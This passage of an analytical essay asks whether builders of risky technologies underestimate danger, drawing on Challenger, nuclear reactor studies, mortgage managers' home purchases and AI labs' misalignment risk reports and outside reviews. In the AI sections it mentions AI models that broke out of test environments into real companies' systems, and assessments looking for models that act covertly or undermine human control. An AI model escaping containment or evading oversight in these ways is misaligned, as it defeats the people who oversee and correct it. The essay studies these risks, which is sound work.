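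A case in which one person changed roles within an evening avoids some of these problems. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold, and NASA officials objected. According to testimony to the commission, Thiokol's managers then talked in private, and a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, now supported it. He had learned nothing new about the seals, and no one had replaced him. But his decision doesn't show that he lowered his estimate of the risk. He may have thought the launch just as dangerous as before and given in to NASA, an important customer.

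### Vaughan's account of drifting standards

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers had gambled against their engineers' advice. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces the history of the O-rings through NASA's documents and interviews. Hot gas first damaged a seal on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The engineers and managers responsible for the joint studied the damage and decided the risk was acceptable. When more damage appeared on later flights, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. Some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch the night before had helped to approve earlier flights.

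Feynman's appendix gives an example of such a drift, involving the turbine blades in the main engines' fuel pumps. Originally, two samples of a part had to run without failure for twice as long as NASA wanted to use it, and aviation regulators count a crack as a failure. After cracks appeared, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the same running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Defenders of the limit cited a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, so no engine had failed.

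Each of these steps could seem reasonable to someone who had accepted the one before, even if they had no wish to believe that the blades were safe. But every step made it easier to keep flying, whereas habit alone should sometimes have led to tighter standards. Vaughan explains that pressures of money and schedule had become part of how people at NASA normally thought about their work. On this account there is still a motive, but it belongs to the organisation, and a new employee could pick up the resulting way of thinking without sharing the motive.

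The Columbia accident gives her account some support. By 2003 NASA had come to treat foam striking the shuttle as a maintenance problem, much as it had once accepted damaged seals, though many of the people had changed in the 17 years since Challenger. This makes it harder to blame a few unusually complacent managers, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning, because the new managers faced similar pressures. Drift also fails to explain why people at Marshall who worked on the same engine gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of hundreds. It fits the O-ring judgments, on which people in the two roles agreed for years, much better than it fits these estimates.

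Feynman found that the shuttle's flight software team, unlike some other parts of the programme, had kept its standards high. A separate group tested the programs as though it were a hostile customer, and the team treated any error found late in testing as serious.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Reviewers can also examine a risk estimate after it is finished. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study had begun under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Rasmussen's team listed the ways an accident could start, worked out which safety systems would then have to fail, and combined the probabilities. They estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The summary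 compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the same commission. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had, in general, greatly understated their margins of error. It also criticised the summary as a poor description of the full study. The group included both the physicist Frank von Hippel, a critic of the study, and a member from the electricity industry's research institute, so any one side's stake is unlikely to explain its verdict. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

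One of the reviewers' concerns was that a single cause can disable several safety systems together. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of one pump's failures come from something that also stops the other, such as a fire in shared cabling, both will fail together about once in 1,000. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally started such a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks.

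Criticism of the margins of error can matter more than it seems to, even if the central figure does not change. Suppose the best guess is 1 in 20,000 a year, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is more than five times as high. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a multiplicative scale, the average of the possible rates is about 1 in 12,000. If there is instead a 5% chance that the rate is more than 30 times as high, the average is about 1 in 2,400. So two groups could agree on the central figure and still expect very different numbers of accidents. A survey that collects only best guesses would not detect this kind of overconfidence among builders.

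The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came two months after the commission withdrew its endorsement, when American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of an accident by then was only about 2%. One accident cannot show that the figure was wrong, but it is more surprising if the figure's margins of error were narrow than if they were wide.

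### Agreeing on the risk but not on the reasons

AI companies now publish risk assessments that outsiders review. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated as low the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which examines advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected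 a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on the models' limited capability. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company would probably catch many of the other problems before they led to catastrophe. METR put much less weight on these last two claims.

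The difference matters because the two kinds of reason will not last equally long. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, a harmful disposition and a failure of safeguards. With invented numbers, a company and a reviewer could reach the same estimate like this:

| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 20% | 0.2% |
| If so, it is disposed to | 1% | 20% |
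| If so, safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk now | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Overall risk once models are certainly capable | 0.1% | 10% |

A survey today would find no gap between the two, but their estimates for a more capable model differ by a factor of 100. In its reasoning, the company also gives more credit to its own work. Motivated reasoning could explain this pattern, but so could Van den Steen's model, in which even people with no such motive credit their successes to their own choices.

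However, Anthropic may have known more. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. If reviewers with fuller access come to trust the training and safeguards more, that will suggest that what Anthropic's staff learned on the job explains their greater confidence. That explanation will be less convincing if the reviewers' doubts remain. Jurkovic and colleagues' agreement with Anthropic that the risk is "low" is also not fully independent, since reviewers who start from a company's conclusion may stay close to it.

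METR had raised similar doubts before. Its review of an earlier report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2026), agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. The review relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Like the shuttle's 24 flights, that is good evidence against frequent failures but poor evidence against rare ones. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

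Such disagreements can easily arise because nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standard, precise safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Even good scores on tests of a model's behaviour may mean only that training taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

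### What embedded assessors can see and publish

Comparing builders with assessors works best when both have the same evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR staff would receive access similar to that of employees, to close the gap between what outsiders and the company understand. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other assessors have less freedom; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

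METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project separate from the embedded access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

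OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the team and chooses which employees they can speak to.

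In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

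thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule bears directly on the comparison of roles. Feynman found the split between engineers and managers by asking them, and an assessor who found a similar split in this way at OpenAI would probably need the company's confirmation before publishing it.

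### Who becomes an assessor

Assessors have stakes too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of METR's November assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR says anyone who received such an offer would now have to withdraw from the work. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff owned shares in Anthropic at the time, but it acknowledged in May that some staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board.

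These ties could make an assessor lenient, and so could the hope of being invited back, since the companies decide whom to let in. In one experiment, auditors tended to favour a client they had only imagined. Selection probably has the opposite effect, because the job, like safety research, is likely to attract people who are already worried. An organisation that exists to find dangerous behaviour also has some interest in the danger being real.

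A gap between Anthropic's estimate and METR's would therefore not show which of them was biased. When both rate the risk as low, that is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's rating does not come only from its commercial interest, because METR's staff probably started out more worried than most people. It is weaker evidence that the rating is right. Many people at both organisations come from the same small community and know the same arguments, so they could easily have overlooked the same problem.

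## What insiders do when acting on their belief is costly

Almost all the evidence so far concerns what people say about a risk. A builder could privately think the danger high and still give a survey or an assessor a low figure. The builder would then have no low belief for self-selection or motivated reasoning to explain. People's decisions about their own money and careers provide a check, because acting on a belief they don't hold can lose them money or harm their careers.

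### Mortgage managers and their own houses

The best study of this kind is about finance. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that the sellers had seen the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking up what people in the business had done with their own homes.

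The study sampled 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice-presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the industry's main conference in early 2006. It compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. It also compared the managers with 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, matched to them by age and place of work. Public records showed what each person bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

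A manager who expected a crash should have sold a home, or at least avoided buying another. Adding up the yearly rates for 2004 to 2006 gives these figures:

| Per 100 homeowners, 2004–2006 | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Second homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home | 29 | 22 | 20 |

The managers were no quicker to sell, and they bought more. The difference from the analysts was clearest in 2005, when the managers made about 7 more purchases per 100 owners after the researchers adjusted for age and for already owning several homes. The difference from the lawyers that year could be due to chance. The managers therefore showed no sign of unusual caution, though they may not have been unusually bold either.

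Their decisions also cost them money. By the end of 2010, the managers' returns were 3.8 percentage points lower than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. For both the analysts and the lawyers, returns were about 2 points lower.

These results suggest sincere error more than concealment. Someone who knew a crash was coming and hid it from investors would still have wanted to protect their own savings. The managers who sold mortgage securities had the most to hide, yet their trading in homes did 6 points worse than that of the managers who bought the securities. The managers' lead over the analysts in home purchases was also larger in southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York, though the Californian comparison included only 52 people.

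Cheng and his co-authors also found little evidence that the managers had seen the crash coming but bought houses anyway because they had large bonuses to spend. The average income of those buying homes had risen by 37% since the start of the decade. If they had known that the good years were ending, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, but they didn't. Nor did they shift more of the risk to their lenders. Like the analysts, they typically borrowed about 80% of the price, and they did not favour states where lenders find it hard to pursue people who default.

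A purchase puts only a rough limit on how likely the buyer thought a crash was. Suppose a second home will either lose 30% of its value or gain 10%. Someone buying purely as an investment should buy only if they think the chance of a loss is below 25%. A buyer who also wants to spend summers there might accept a higher chance. The managers could therefore have thought a crash was possible without expecting one.

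They could also have bet against the housing market in ways that don't appear in property records, although such bets were difficult and expensive. The study doesn't measure what they thought of loans to risky borrowers, either. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called some of the securities garbage. A manager could know that a particular security was bad and still not expect house prices to fall across the country, much as an engineer can know that a valve is faulty and still think the plant is safe.

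### Why sincere error fits both explanations

The managers may have been optimistic about housing before they went into mortgages. People who expected house prices to keep rising would have been more drawn to the work, and banks that wanted to expand their mortgage business would have been more likely to hire them. Or the managers may have started with ordinary views and become optimistic because their bonuses depended on the boom. Either way, they would have bought second homes in 2005. Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot show why the managers failed to see the problem. They also leave open the possibility that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed it.

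The poor results of those who sold the securities are consistent with both motivated reasoning and self-selection. Sellers had a stronger motive than buyers to believe in the product, but optimists may also have been more willing to take selling jobs. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis did 6.7 points worse with their own homes than managers at the firms whose shares did best. The firms that did worst may have encouraged wishful thinking, or they may have hired optimists and failed as a result, as in Kovarik's example.

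The managers' adjusted lead over the analysts averaged 1 purchase per 100 owners a year in 2000 and 2001, and about 4 from 2004 to 2006. The increase looks like an effect of the work, but Cheng and colleagues chose people who were in the business in 2006, some of whom may have joined during the boom because they already believed in it. Property records go back further than most careers, so a researcher could compare what each manager bought before and after joining. If the managers were already buying more than the analysts before they joined, that would point to selection.

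If wishful thinking did cause the error, it was surprisingly strong. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people should be most biased when mistakes do them little harm, but the managers had their own houses at stake. Perhaps they could not believe one thing at work and another at home, so a belief that was useful at work led to expensive mistakes at home.

### Hinton, Bengio and Kokotajlo

Investments are much weaker evidence of how much AI developers fear extinction. A manager who expected house prices to crash could save money by selling, but a researcher who expects extinction gains nothing by selling shares, because the cash would be just as useless afterwards. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 30% still has reason to keep the shares, which might be worth a great deal if humanity survives. Keeping them is therefore compatible with almost any estimate. Leaving a job or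 publicly disowning an earlier view is a better sign of sincerity.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 after ten years so that he could speak freely about its dangers. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind. That March, while still at Google, he had told CBS only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. He has since put the chance of that at 10% to 20%, according to Axios.

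Hinton changed his mind at least partly about how soon such machines would arrive, so his earlier calm doesn't show that he thought they were safe. He was also alarmed before he resigned, so losing his salary can't have caused the alarm. Leaving clearly changed how freely he spoke. At 75, with a long career behind him, he probably gave up less by resigning than a younger researcher would have.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was a professor in Montreal and had no job at a frontier lab to resign from, but he too changed his public position in 2023 and turned his research towards safety. In an essay on his website that August, he wrote that he had been short-sighted and had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI, partly because human-level AI had seemed so far off. He also wrote that researchers find it hard to face the danger because doing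 so means questioning the value of their own work.

This is unusually direct testimony about motivated reasoning, from someone who had more pride than money at stake. But Bengio also gives an innocent reason for having looked away, and he could not easily tell from memory how much each reason contributed. People who have changed their minds may also judge their former selves harshly.

Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on the risks of AI at nonprofits and was already worried when he joined OpenAI in 2022. According to the New York Times, he had once predicted that human-level AI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024, two months after he left, he saw a 50% chance of it by 2027 and a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. On leaving, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although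 this put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares, and he kept them.

His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he could have left quietly with the shares. It doesn't show that 70% is the right figure. His case also doesn't fit either explanation for low estimates, since he was already worried when he took the job and became no less worried while doing it.

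The typical AI researcher did not grow more worried in these years, although AI was improving quickly. The median estimate of extinction risk in the AI Impacts surveys was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Progress could have worried people wherever they worked, but it doesn't by itself explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their views so much. But they are famous partly because they changed their views, and among thousands of researchers a few would probably have done so in any period.

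### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 100 million views. Fortune also noted that more senior people had said similar things at least four times since 2023. Those earlier warnings reached far fewer people.

Coxon read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, while still at school, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. In 2023 he joined OpenAI to work on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. A friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he stayed. Coxon says he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary.

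That assumption may have been reasonable in 2023. It was also convenient, because it let him take the danger seriously and carry on with the work. Someone in his position, if surveyed only on the chance of catastrophe, could have given a low figure without saying that it depended on governments stepping in. But no dated estimate of his from those years is public. His account comes from interviews after he resigned, when he knew how events had turned out.

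The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he quit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he left after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing for Anthropic, since he gained nothing by talking up the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and he became famous, although he says he decided to leave before asking anyone in the AI safety community for advice.

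In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but kept going because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. If he is right, a survey might find that the average estimate of the risk is low at OpenAI and high at Anthropic, although people at both companies do similar work.

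Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe, whereas managers' private decisions in the housing study gave no sign of hidden fear. Nobody else can check the conversations he relies on, but two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported much of what he said about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

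Marks's observation counts against the idea that a larger financial stake lowers risk estimates, since senior staff usually own more shares. But many of Anthropic's senior people joined when it was a small company founded by former OpenAI staff with a strong interest in safety, so they may have started out more worried than later recruits. They may also see more evidence. Marks pointed to AI models that had recently broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems, and staff at the labs probably learn more about such incidents than the public does.

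### Leaving and staying on the same estimate

Hubinger stayed, although he said that Coxon was correct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* suggests that they disagreed about whether fear of a less careful competitor is a good enough reason to continue. Their different choices may also reflect their jobs, since Hubinger works on making AI safe, whereas Coxon had spent nearly all of his three years making models more capable.

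For someone who cares only about reducing the risk, the decision to stay depends on whether their presence raises or lowers it, not on how high it is. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of extinction at 10%. One thinks it would be 10.01% if they left, because a less careful person would take the job. The other thinks it would be 9.99%, because the lab would move a little more slowly. A hundredth of a percent of 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, so the first has a strong reason to stay and the second has an equally strong reason to leave.

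Motivated reasoning can affect even a builder whose risk estimate is high. An employee who cannot believe that the technology is safe may still believe that their own work helps, or that a rival would do worse. These beliefs may be true, and they justify the job as well as a belief that the technology is safe would. They are also harder to test, because nobody can observe what the lab would have done without that employee. Researchers who survey employees only about the risk can't detect this bias, and might count such an employee as evidence against motivated reasoning.

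Other people's job moves that autumn also did not follow their risk estimates. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR and later wrote that humanity might not survive the race between AI companies. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the week Coxon resigned, and warned at the time that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction within a decade at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to the Free Press Journal.

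People who become less worried rarely make the news. Suppose that a year's work at a lab with 1,000 staff makes 100 of them more worried and 300 less worried. If two of the 100 resign with a public warning and everyone else carries on, the public hears only from two people who became more worried, even though the average estimate of the risk among staff could have fallen.

### Leaders whose tone changed while they stayed

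Company leaders speak in public often enough to leave a dated record of their views, whether or not they resign. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a November 2023 interview, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct and that he expected the best world ever. In a September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI, the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the job market.

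Altman's stake in AI had grown enormously, so this is what motivated reasoning would look like from outside. But his statements don't contradict each other, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could call AI the greatest threat to humanity and still expect humanity to survive. He may have become more hopeful because ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked. That would be learning from evidence, though ChatGPT's behavior may be a poor guide to how far more capable systems will behave. Or he may have believed the same thing throughout and chosen his words to suit investors and regulators.

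By early September 2026, Altman's tone had changed again. Axios reports that he and other OpenAI leaders were saying that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase. OpenAI had more at stake than ever, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported value of more than $1 trillion. His stated concern rose anyway, which suggests that a growing stake was not enough to keep it low. But AI had also become much more capable, and a warning can serve a company's interests too.

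Dario Amodei's record shows that tone can be a misleading guide to someone's risk estimate. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, partly to counter his reputation as a pessimist. In 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, the top of his earlier range. The two questions were not quite the same, but nothing suggests that his estimate had fallen.

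### Joining a lab with the bias in mind

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In 2021 he had published an estimate of about 5% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. When he announced his move, he wrote that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic seemed to be.

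Carlsmith thought the job might distort his judgement, because he would be surrounded by people who shared a particular outlook and would hold shares that would lose value if the company put safety first. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly because he could give some of the money away and partly because he wanted the security and freedom the money would bring. He refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something.

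Another Anthropic employee who discussed the question with him thought shares caused very little bias compared with friends, status and a secure job. The experiment with buyers' and sellers' advisers fits that view, but the advisers underestimated their own bias, so an employee's impression is a poor measure of how biased they are.

Carlsmith's published estimates are more useful because they date from before he had a job at a lab to protect. If he gives a lower figure in a few years, readers can compare it with what he wrote in 2022 and ask what new evidence explains the change. They can't do this for Coxon, who made no public estimate before joining OpenAI.

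## How a study of AI developers could separate the two

Researchers could collect dated risk estimates like Carlsmith's from hundreds of people who might one day work at a frontier lab, then ask them again later, whether or not they joined one. The British panel that was used to study the self-employed worked this way, recruiting members before anyone knew which of them would start a business. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI developers, but researchers in other fields have tried most parts of the design.

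### Asking before the offer

Motivated reasoning can start while people are waiting for an offer, so the first questionnaire should reach them before they apply. Researchers could recruit doctoral students in machine learning, for instance. If they can only start with applicants, they should survey them before the company makes any offers. A university should run the survey and withhold the answers from employers, because applicants may otherwise write what they think the company wants to read, which could be a high risk estimate at a lab known for worrying about safety.

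Researchers should use a questionnaire with the same wording every time to ask how likely very capable AI is by a given date and how likely a catastrophe would be if such AI existed. They should repeat it every few months with everyone, including people who turn down an offer, people the labs reject and people who never apply. Anyone who changes team, receives shares or resigns should get an extra questionnaire as close to the event as possible. Someone comparable whose job hasn't changed should answer it in the same week, so that researchers don't mistake a reaction to the news for an effect of the move. Transfers that the company imposes are the most informative, since an engineer who asks to join a safety team has probably already become more worried.

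### Applicants who just miss out

Among candidates of nearly equal merit, luck plays a large part in who gets a job at a lab. Researchers can use this luck, as they can with admissions to Teach for America, which recruits graduates to teach for two years in schools with many poor pupils. Since 2007 the program has scored its finalists and made offers to most of those above a cutoff and only some of those below it. The cutoff changes from year to year, and neither applicants nor staff know where it is, so finalists just above it should have started out with much the same beliefs as those just below.

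Conn, Lovison and Mo (2020) report in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education* that finalists just above the cutoff were 30 percentage points more likely to teach than those just below. They therefore multiplied any difference between the two groups' beliefs by roughly three to estimate the effect of teaching. Agreement that every American child can get an excellent education averaged 77 out of 100 among the teachers and an estimated 66 among similar finalists who did not teach. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, had already found that taking part in the program made people more optimistic about poor children's prospects.

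Self-selection can't explain the difference, so working on a problem can itself make people more hopeful about it. But the cutoff can't show whether the teachers learned what poor children can do or wanted to believe that two hard years had been worthwhile.

Conn and colleagues also tested whether being admitted, rather than teaching, had changed people's views. They found smaller effects for admission, but this is weak evidence that teaching was the cause, because their method would almost always give that result. The cutoff changed people's chances of an offer more than their chances of teaching, so the same difference in beliefs is scaled up less when estimating the effect of admission. They then compared admitted finalists who taught with those who did not, and found differences on 15 of 19 measures. Self-selection could explain those differences, since people chose whether to accept.

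A lab could run a similar comparison if its interviewers scored every finalist and the company kept the records. Rejected finalists could supply the figure that nobody had observed in the worked example near the start, the 6% that builders would have given without the job:

| Group | Before applying | Some years later |
|---|---|---|
| Students who never apply | 10% | 9% |
| Finalists just below the bar, rejected | 7% | 6% |
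| Finalists just above the bar, hired | 7% | 4% |

The hired finalists end up 2 points below the rejected ones, and that difference is the effect of the work. The other 3 points of the final gap come from selection. This assumes that everyone above the bar joins and that nobody below it finds a similar job. But a finalist whom Anthropic rejects may well go to OpenAI, and comparing that person with Anthropic's recruits would then show only how the two companies differ.

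Rejection might also change people's minds. Someone turned down by a lab may decide that the lab was reckless anyway, which would widen the gap between the risk estimates of hired and rejected finalists even if the job itself had no effect. Researchers could check for this by surveying all the finalists a week or two after the decision, before the successful ones start work.

### Keeping the leavers

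Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that several safety staff resigned from major labs in the months before September 2026. A study that reached people only through their work accounts would have lost all of them. As a precaution, Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, an earlier analysis of the Teach for America survey, emailed everyone at the address on their application form. The organisation had newer addresses for its former teachers, but Mo and Conn used the old ones so that bad addresses would be equally common in both groups.

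Even so, 27% of former teachers completed the survey after up to eight reminders, compared with 18% of the finalists who had not taught. Finalists who replied resembled those who did not in most recorded respects apart from race, but nobody could check whether they had the same beliefs.

A few missing people can change the result. Suppose 236 people join labs, and two years later researchers can still reach 200 of them, whose estimates have fallen by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. If the other 36 left in alarm and their estimates rose by one standard deviation, the average change among all 236 is almost zero. Researchers should therefore collect personal addresses at the start, pay leavers at least as much as current staff for taking part, and report how much the missing people would have to differ from the rest to overturn the result.

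People who leave a lab no longer see its latest test results, so researchers should keep asking them about one model they worked on, because they have already seen most of the evidence about it. If their estimates of its danger rise after they leave, and the estimates of colleagues who stayed do not, not having seen newer results is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Motive or learning

A study can separate motivated reasoning from learning by giving all the groups the same new evidence and comparing how far their estimates move. Suppose an evaluator's test gives the right verdict on a model three times in four, whether the model is dangerous or safe. Someone who puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10% should raise that to 25% if it fails the test and lower it to 3.6% if it passes. A recruit who drops to 3.6% after the good result but rises only to 15% after the bad one is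 giving the bad news less than half its proper weight. If rejected finalists do the same, the job isn't the cause, but if recruits do it only after they have joined, motivated reasoning becomes much more likely.

*Bayesian or biased?* used this kind of benchmark to study political beliefs, comparing people's answers with those an unbiased reasoner would give. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the benchmark. AI developers would presumably score well, so a bias found in the general public may not apply to them.

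An engineer may also discount a bad result for a good reason, such as having seen the same evaluator raise false alarms. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. People first name a figure that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. A source that may or may not be honest then tells them the true figure is higher or lower. Since both seemed equally likely, neither message gives an unbiased person a reason to trust the source more or less. People nevertheless trusted sources more when the message suited their politics, on topics such as crime, climate change and gun laws. Lab staff could guess how many serious AI incidents a public database recorded last year and then judge a source in the same way. If they trusted the source more when it gave a lower number than when it gave a higher one, and had not done so before they were hired,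 prior knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

According to Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, scholars now mostly agree that a convincing test has to vary the motive itself. Researchers can't randomly assign careers, but they could find a safety test that two rival companies' models both failed in the same way, and randomly choose which company's result each employee reads about. If employees at both companies find the result more worrying when it concerns the rival, at least one group is probably wrong.

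Researchers could also compare two engineers who joined the same team a few weeks apart, one before and one after an investment round raised the share price. The two can gain very different amounts from their shares, but both see the same test results and know about the higher price, so a gap that opens between their risk estimates would suggest that the money influenced them. Vesting dates, when staff come to own shares they were promised, are less useful because staff know the dates in advance and may adjust their beliefs months earlier.

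METR's six people at Anthropic are also a useful comparison because they have much of the evidence that employees have but no shares in the company. If their risk estimates fell as much after they got access as new employees' estimates did after joining, the evidence itself would probably be reassuring. However, six people are far too few for a statistical test.

### Forecasts that come due

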